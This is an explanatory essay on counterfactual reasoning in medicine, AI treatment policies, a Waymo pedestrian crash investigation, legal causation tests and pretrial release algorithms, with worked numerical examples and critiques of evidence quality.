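- **Number needed to treat.** Doctors often quote how many patients they must treat to prevent one death. The usual formula divides 1 by the average effect, which gives about 3.6 for men. Mueller and Pearl would divide 1 by the probability of benefit, which gives about 2.0. Their figure counts the lives the drug saves but does not subtract the deaths it causes.

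Knowing that a drug harms some people can also give researchers a reason to look for a way to identify them. If doctors could recognise the 210 men whom the drug would kill and treat all the others, 700 of every 1,000 men would survive.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, point out that the example already contains such a marker, namely what each man would choose. The drug raises survival from 0 to 70% among men who want it and lowers it from 70% to 0 among men who do not. A doctor who asks a man what he would choose can therefore decide from average effects alone. If men choose for themselves, 700 of 1,000 survive, far more than if all of them take the drug. But among women, 399 of 1,000 survive if they choose for themselves, compared with 489 if all of them take the drug.

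Sarvet and Stensrud compare two definitions of harm. Under the counterfactual definition, a treatment does harm if some people would die with it but live without it. Under their "interventionist" definition, it does harm if it raises the death rate in some group that doctors could identify. They prove that combined trial and survey data reveal one kind of harm exactly when they reveal the other, provided the analysis groups patients by the treatment they would choose. This result concerns only whether the data reveal any harm, so it does not settle how much weight harm deserves. Both methods can also miss harm when a drug kills some people in every group but saves more, because the data may then fit a drug that harms nobody.

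### Do the trial and the survey describe the same people?

The derivation for men depends on comparing the 70% who survived in the survey with the 49% who would survive if everyone took the drug. But the 49% comes from the trial, whose participants may have been sicker than the men in the survey. If 59% of the men in the survey would have survived with the drug, the smallest possible share of men harmed would fall from 21% to 11%, and it would fall to zero if 70% would have survived.

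Mueller and Pearl assume that both studies draw on the same population and that people respond to the drug the same way in both. They acknowledge that trials often violate these assumptions, because trials recruit by strict health criteria and taking part can create fears and expectations that affect the response. Dawid and Senn consider the assumptions highly implausible. They cite TARGET, a study of arthritis drugs with two nearly identical parts. Some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen, and others compared it with ibuprofen. Even among patients who took lumiracoxib, outcomes differed between the two parts. A trial and a survey would usually differ much more.

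Exact answers also require unusually neat data. In the example, every man would have died if he had made the opposite choice about taking the drug. Dawid and Senn combine the same trial results with less extreme survey results and find that the share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 12%. A doctor who gives extra weight to harm might decide differently at 0% than at 12%.

### Evaluating a policy that nobody has followed

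The examples so far involve one decision, but patients in intensive care need many, each of which depends on how they responded to the last. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to hospital records to find policies for making these decisions. Good outcomes, such as survival, are assigned rewards, and the algorithm looks for the policy that would produce the highest total. Since no doctor has followed that policy, researchers have to estimate its results from patients who were treated in other ways, which is called off-policy evaluation.

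The most direct method, *importance sampling*, uses only the patients whose treatment matched the policy's recommendations at every step. Each patient is weighted by 1 divided by the probability that doctors would choose that whole sequence of treatments. If doctors match the policy half the time at each of ten steps, the probability of a complete match is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Among 10,000 patients, about 10 would match, and each would count as 1,024 patients. If two of those ten died, the estimated death rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%. With 20 steps, even a million patients would yield only about one complete match.

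The matching patients also tend to be those with short stays. Suppose each decision has a 50% chance of matching. If 5,000 patients need three decisions each and another 5,000 need ten, about 625 of the first group match on every decision but only about five of the second. The weights correct for this difference on average, but five patients are still too few for a reliable estimate of how long-stay patients would fare. The weights are also wrong if doctors relied on something that the records omit, such as how ill a patient looked.

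Another method, *fitted Q-evaluation*, works backwards from the last treatment decision. For that decision, a model learns to predict the outcome from the patient's condition and treatment. For the decision before it, the model learns to predict the outcome of each treatment assuming the policy chooses the last treatment, and so on back to the first decision. The method uses all the records, including those of patients whose treatment only partly matched the policy. But if doctors never gave a treatment to a certain kind of patient, the model has to extrapolate, and its estimate may look just as certain as it would with data. A digital twin trained on the same records would have the same problem.

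### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It learned from about 17,000 intensive-care admissions for sepsis. Every four hours, it recommended one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. In records from other hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations.

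That comparison can make a useless policy look good. If the policy were never to give vasopressors, for example, the patients whose care matched it would mostly be those too well to need the drugs, so they would usually survive. Adjusting for recorded measurements helps only to the extent that those measurements capture how ill the patients were.

In 2019, Omer Gottesman and colleagues used sepsis as an example in their guidelines for judging such systems. They advised readers to ask whether the algorithm had access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients the estimate actually depended on, and whether the policy would recommend sensible treatments for new patients. Other critics questioned the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients.

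### When to start vasopressin

Doctors treating septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low, usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add a second one, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) later studied the narrower question of when to add vasopressin, using reinforcement learning, in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS). They had data on 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. They trained the model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on the rest, most of whom came from other hospitals.

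| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time of starting, after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Kalimouttou and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate that the rule would earn 31 more reward points than the doctors' decisions (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). The researchers designed this reward themselves, so the points do not translate directly into lives saved. Patients whose doctors had acted much as the rule would have also had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjusting for recorded differences. Jason Lesnick, who summarised these results for clinicians, found them interesting but not enough to change practice.

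CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* describes the 19% as an improvement on usual care. But all the patients received usual care, and the study compared those whose care happened to resemble the rule with those whose care did not. The rule would also give vasopressin to at least 56% of patients who did not receive it, so much of its predicted benefit is for patients whose doctors had decided against the drug.

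*ABC'S of AI* advises caution because the apparent benefit was larger than earlier evidence would suggest. In randomised trials, patients who received vasopressin or similar drugs were 0.95 times as likely to die as other patients (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). Those trials did not rule out a benefit from better timing, which some observational studies suggested. In one study, patients who started vasopressin within six hours had 31% lower odds of death after adjustment (ICU Management & Practice, 2025).

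*Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) reports contrary evidence from 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol called for vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. An irregular heartbeat developed in 9 of the 19 patients (47%) who started vasopressin earlier than the protocol specified and 5 of the 38 (13%) who did not receive it when the protocol called for it. Both groups were small, and they may have differed in other ways.

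*Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, 2026) reports that starting vasopressin earlier improved neither mortality nor other outcomes in a randomised trial. The trial was very probably VASSPR, which ran in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternated between recommending vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 µg/kg/min and recommending it at 0.4 µg/kg/min, according to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial.

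This result is evidence against a large average benefit from starting earlier, but it does not rule out a modest one. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants. If about 40% of patients died, a trial of that size could measure the difference in mortality to within about 4 percentage points at best. The odds ratio in OVISS would correspond to a difference of about 5 points. Doctors in VASSPR were also free not to follow the recommendation, which would make any effect harder to detect.

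The trial did not test the OVISS rule, which chooses a time for each patient instead of applying one threshold to everyone. The rule could still help if it identifies the patients who benefit. HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reports that researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings. To find out whether the model saves lives, they would need to compare patients whose doctors receive its advice with similar patients whose doctors do not, ideally with patients assigned to the two groups at random.

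Newer systems still rely on retrospective comparisons. VentPilot, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, recommends settings for mechanical ventilators. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), patients whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's recommendations spent 5.0 more days off the ventilator in a test on 283 patients and 3.1 more in a test on 1,011 patients at another hospital. VentPilot also scored higher than the doctors in fitted Q-evaluation. Neither method assigned anyone to care guided by the system, so the differences may have arisen because healthier patients were easier to treat in the way it recommends.

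### Averages, ranges and individual patients

A trial that randomly assigned hospitals to use the OVISS rule could show its average effect in patients like those enrolled. That would be enough for a similar hospital to decide whether to adopt the rule. Existing records provide much weaker evidence of an average benefit, because the adjustment may have missed important differences between patients.

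Such a trial would still give only a range for the share of patients who benefit. Neither the trial nor the learned rule would show that a particular patient who died would have lived with an earlier dose.

Choosing a treatment often requires less information than predicting its result. Dawid and Senn note that trial participants are rarely typical, so the survival rates in a trial may not apply to a new patient. But the treatment with the better average result in the trial may still be the better choice for her. Researchers reason similarly when they compare two versions of a drug in healthy young volunteers. Elderly patients may have very different levels of the drug in their blood, but researchers expect the ratio between the levels from the two versions to be about the same as in the volunteers.

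Such studies can also test whether individual predictions are worth making, because each volunteer takes both versions. Dawid and Senn describe one by Shumaker and Metzler in which volunteers took each version twice, which let the researchers separate lasting differences between people from chance variation. They found no evidence that the ratio differed from person to person. The average across all volunteers estimated each person's ratio better than that person's own measurements did.

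## What can counterfactual estimates support in crash investigations and courts?

Crash investigators and courts ask how a single past event would have gone if someone had acted differently, whereas a doctor can often choose a treatment from average effects alone.

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car waiting in a queue and hurried across the street in front of it. The next vehicle in the queue, a large SUV, stood between her and the approaching Waymo. She reported minor injuries.

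In *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, Waymo stated that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said its peer-reviewed model estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

### The driver in the model

The model is apparently NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Waymo (2022) describes it as a driver who never gets distracted or tired. The model has two parts, one for when the driver responds and one for how hard the driver then brakes or steers. According to The Robot Report, response time is counted from the moment something surprises the driver, and it varies with how the situation develops.

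The evidence for the first part comes from SHRP2, a large US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström et al., 2024) fitted a model of this kind to crashes and near-crashes from that study. This is a good reason to trust the model's typical response times, but a weaker reason to trust a single impact speed for one crash, because attentive people respond differently and Waymo gave no range around its 14 mph.

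In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) applied the model to reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. They simulated 16 conflicts in which one driver had to respond to another road user's sudden action, first with Waymo's system as the responding driver and then with NIEON.

| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
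| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

These results compare Waymo's system with the model but don't test the model against people, since no attentive human drove through the same 16 conflicts. Scanlon and colleagues also state that no human driver is as consistently attentive as the modeled one, so the model is a more demanding standard than an average driver's reactions.

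It is less demanding in another respect, because NIEON models the human's response only once a conflict has begun and starts from whatever the automated car was already doing. In Santa Monica, the modeled human would therefore have been driving at 17 mph because the Waymo was.

Waymo has since introduced a new reference driver, developed with Delft University of Technology, but the 14 mph figure came from the older model. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new model represents how "a careful and competent human driver responds to traffic conflicts". This description, too, is about responding to a conflict.

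### How much depends on the approach speed

Neither Waymo's statement nor the NTSB's preliminary report gives the distance at which the girl came into view. The following calculation is therefore an illustration and not a reconstruction of the crash. Suppose a driver takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at 6.9 metres per second squared. At 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, the car covers 5.7 metres before the brakes act. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes another

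(7.60² − 6.26²) / (2 × 6.9) ≈ 1.35 metres.

A driver who starts at 17 mph and hits the child at 14 mph therefore had about 7 metres. Here is what the same driver would do with the same 7 metres at other speeds:

| Approach speed | Result |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | hits at 25 mph, before the brakes act |
| 17 mph | hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | hits at about 9 mph |
| 14 mph | hits at about 6 mph |
| 12 mph | stops about 0.9 metres short |

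With these numbers, a human who approached at 14 mph would have struck the girl at about the same speed as the Waymo did, despite reacting more slowly, and one who approached at 12 mph would not have struck her. But the speed limit there was 25 mph, and many drivers would have been going faster than 17 mph. Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed.

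Impact speed also depends on reaction time. A driver travelling at 17 mph with 7 metres available hits at about 8 mph if they react in half a second, but at 17 mph if they take a full second.

The table also keeps the car's position fixed at the moment the girl appears. If the driver had slowed to 12 mph three seconds earlier, the car would have been about 7 metres farther back at that moment, with roughly twice the room to stop. Both versions answer "what if the car had been going more slowly?", so an investigator has to say which one they mean.

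Waymo's comparison may well be correct about how a human would have reacted from the same speed and position, which is what an engineer testing the braking software needs to know. But the comparison can't show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed on that street at that time of day.

### What the investigators are asking

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 28 January. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those conditions. The agency also planned to examine how the system is meant to behave near schools at drop-off times, including whether it keeps to speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

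The NTSB places the crash in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph school zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but these figures don't establish it. If the car was 7 metres from the girl when she appeared, it had already travelled about 5 metres past the end of the slower zone, and ordinary acceleration could have taken it from 15 to 17 mph in that distance. The car's speed record would show whether it was speeding in the slower zone.

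NHTSA asked Waymo for its video and for every simulation and analysis of the crash, but the public copy of Waymo's reply does not include the answers. On 9 November 2026, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned the January investigation without reporting an outcome. The article's main subject is a separate, new probe into Waymo cars that pass stopped school buses. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary findings in March.

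### Which human?

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026), Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects to the choice of comparison. He argues that a careful and competent driver would have slowed down before any child was visible, because a child running out between cars is an ordinary event at school drop-off. He considers models like NIEON useful but too narrow to decide whether a crash was avoidable. He also told Axios that such a driver might have taken another route. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, asked Waymo to release the video, which could show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

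Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) accepts Waymo's claim as almost certainly true but still finds the comparison inadequate. It also raises a problem with Koopman's standard. If the standard is set only after a crash, someone can always describe a driver careful enough to have avoided that crash, so no automated car could ever be cleared. The problem is smaller in this case because the school, the double-parked cars and the crossing guard were obvious beforehand. The essay proposes that regulators specify in advance which places demand extra caution, such as school zones during operating hours.

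Such a rule would also help with the counterfactual. If regulators had required 12 mph on that street during drop-off, investigators would have had a definite alternative to simulate. They would still have to establish the distances and the reaction time, but they wouldn't have to argue about which hypothetical driver to use.

### The "but for" test

Someone who sues for negligence must usually show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and that the injury would not have happened but for that failure. In most civil cases the standard of proof is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above one half.

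*Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, an English case from the 1960s, shows how the test works. A night watchman went to hospital after drinking tea that contained arsenic. The doctor on duty sent him home without examining him, and he died there. The court found that the hospital had been negligent, but his widow lost the case because he would probably have died anyway: the staff could not have diagnosed the poisoning and given the antidote in time.

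The court compared what happened with what would have happened under proper care. If someone claimed that Waymo's car was negligent because it approached too fast, the same approach would compare it with a car approaching at a reasonable speed. A simulation that starts the human driver at 17 mph keeps the alleged fault, so it cannot be used to assess that claim. It would be relevant to a claim that the car braked too late.

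The but-for test gives the wrong result when there are two sufficient causes. If two separately started fires reach a house together and either alone would have destroyed it, neither fire passes the test, because the house would have burned down without it. Courts have still held people responsible for such fires, because otherwise nobody would be.

### When a doubled risk is enough

Doctors could say what would have happened to the watchman because they knew how arsenic poisoning progresses. In lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, courts often have no such knowledge about the claimant, only studies of how common a disease is in people with and without the exposure. Some US courts have asked whether the exposure more than doubles the risk. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this rule in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about children with limb defects whose mothers had taken the morning-sickness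 drug Bendectin. The claimants lost because their evidence did not show a doubled risk.

The rule follows from Tian and Pearl's lower bound on the probability of necessity. If p₁ is the risk with the exposure, p₀ the risk without it, and RR = p₁/p₀ the relative risk, then for RR above 1 the bound is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − 1/RR = (RR − 1)/RR.

This exceeds one half exactly when RR is above 2. If 30 of every 1,000 exposed people develop a disease, and only 10 of the 1,000 would have developed it without the exposure, then the exposure was necessary for at least 20 of the 30 cases, or two thirds.

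The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Exposed people would have had the same risk as unexposed people if they had not been exposed. This fails if, for example, people who take a drug were already less healthy.
- The relative risk in the study applies to people like the claimant. Someone who took a tenth of the usual dose may have a much lower one.
- The estimate is precise enough. A study that finds a relative risk of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 5.9, is compatible with no effect at all.

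It still holds if the exposure protects some people, because protective effects could only raise the number of exposed people whose illness was due to the exposure.

For the same reason, an exposure may still be the probable cause when the relative risk is below 2. Suppose that 15 of 1,000 exposed people become ill, compared with 10 without the exposure. The relative risk is 1.5, and the lower bound on the probability of necessity is one third. But that probability could be as high as 1, because the exposure might have caused all 15 cases while preventing 10 others. In Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit over a painkiller, the relative risk in the trial was only about 1.14, but the combined data proved that the drug had killed both users who died.

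It may be hard to believe that an exposure prevents that many cases, but a low relative risk can also mislead for more ordinary reasons. If a chemical triples the risk for a quarter of the population and does nothing to the rest, and both groups start with the same risk, the overall relative risk is 1.5. For a claimant known to belong to the susceptible quarter, the probability that the chemical caused the illness is at least two thirds. For anyone else it could be zero, so a high overall relative risk can overstate the probability for them.

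Timing is another reason. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the 1980s that an exposure can bring a disease forward without changing how many people eventually get it. If everyone who would have become ill at 68 becomes ill at 60 instead, the relative risk in a study that counts cases by age 70 is 1, even though each patient lost eight healthy years because of the exposure.

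A claimant with a relative risk of 1.5 and no other evidence may still lose, because claimants bear the burden of proof. Such a verdict means the evidence was insufficient. The court in *Daubert* allowed that a relative risk below 2 could be combined with other evidence about the individual.

### Simulations as evidence

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a US federal jury can hear an expert's counterfactual estimate only if the side offering it shows the judge that it would help the jury, is based on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for public comment. It would apply the same requirements to machine output presented without an expert.

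US courts often set damages for patent infringement by estimating the royalty the two companies would have agreed on if they had negotiated before the infringement began. In *EcoFactor v. Google*, a dispute over smart thermostats, EcoFactor's expert derived a royalty rate from three earlier licences and told the jury that the licensees had agreed to it. In 2025 the full Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, found that the licences did not support this claim. It ordered a new trial on damages, which the jury had set at about $20 million. The court objected to the lack of facts behind the rate, not to the use of a hypothetical negotiation.

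By the same standard, a party offering a simulation of the Santa Monica crash would need evidence for the distance, the line of sight and the response time. Even a well-supported simulation might not help a jury if it held fixed the speed the parties disputed.

### What would jailed defendants have done?

Criminal courts also make decisions whose alternatives nobody sees. After an arrest, a judge may release the defendant until trial or keep the defendant in jail. Records show whether released defendants came back to court, but nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done if released.

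This makes it hard to tell whether an algorithm could do better than judges. Suppose a judge releases young defendants whose families come to the hearing and jails those who appear alone, and the records contain nothing about families. An algorithm trained on the released defendants will predict that young people with similar records are safe to release, which could be badly wrong for the ones in jail.

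Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using 758,027 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law at the time. Some of its predictions could be checked directly, because judges had released nearly half of the defendants it ranked in the riskiest 1%. More than half of those released failed to appear.

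A fuller comparison of the algorithm with judges relied on some judges being stricter than others. In an invented example, two judges each receive 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. Suppose the algorithm then picks 10 more defendants to jail, the riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. Because the lenient judge had released those 10, the records show how many failed to appear. If 6 did, jailing the 10 would leave 12 failures, 2 fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people in jail.

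The algorithm chooses only from defendants who were released, so nobody has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. But the comparison relies on cases being assigned effectively at random, so that the two judges receive similar defendants. If the strict judges had received more dangerous defendants, their higher number of failures would not be evidence of worse judgement. In New York, which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day, so Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who sat in the same borough at similar times.

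Kleinberg and colleagues found that stricter judges did not simply jail the riskiest of the defendants whom lenient judges would have released. If the stricter judges had chosen these additional defendants by predicted risk, they could have jailed about half as many and achieved the same reduction in failures to appear. Jailing the same number by predicted risk would have made the reduction about three quarters larger.

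In their better-known estimates, Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that replacing the judges' decisions entirely with the algorithm's could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more failures. These figures include defendants whom judges had jailed and the algorithm would release. The researchers had to fill in these defendants' missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records, which assumes that judges had not noticed signs of risk that the records didn't show. For example, 150 of 1,000 such people might be predicted to miss court if released. If judges had jailed them for good reasons missing from the records, the true number might be 300.

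Differences between judges can't remove that assumption for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail. The data don't show what these defendants would do if released, just as data on a drug don't show how it would affect patients who never receive it. A city could learn more by releasing some of these defendants, but the risk would fall partly on potential victims who had no say in the experiment.
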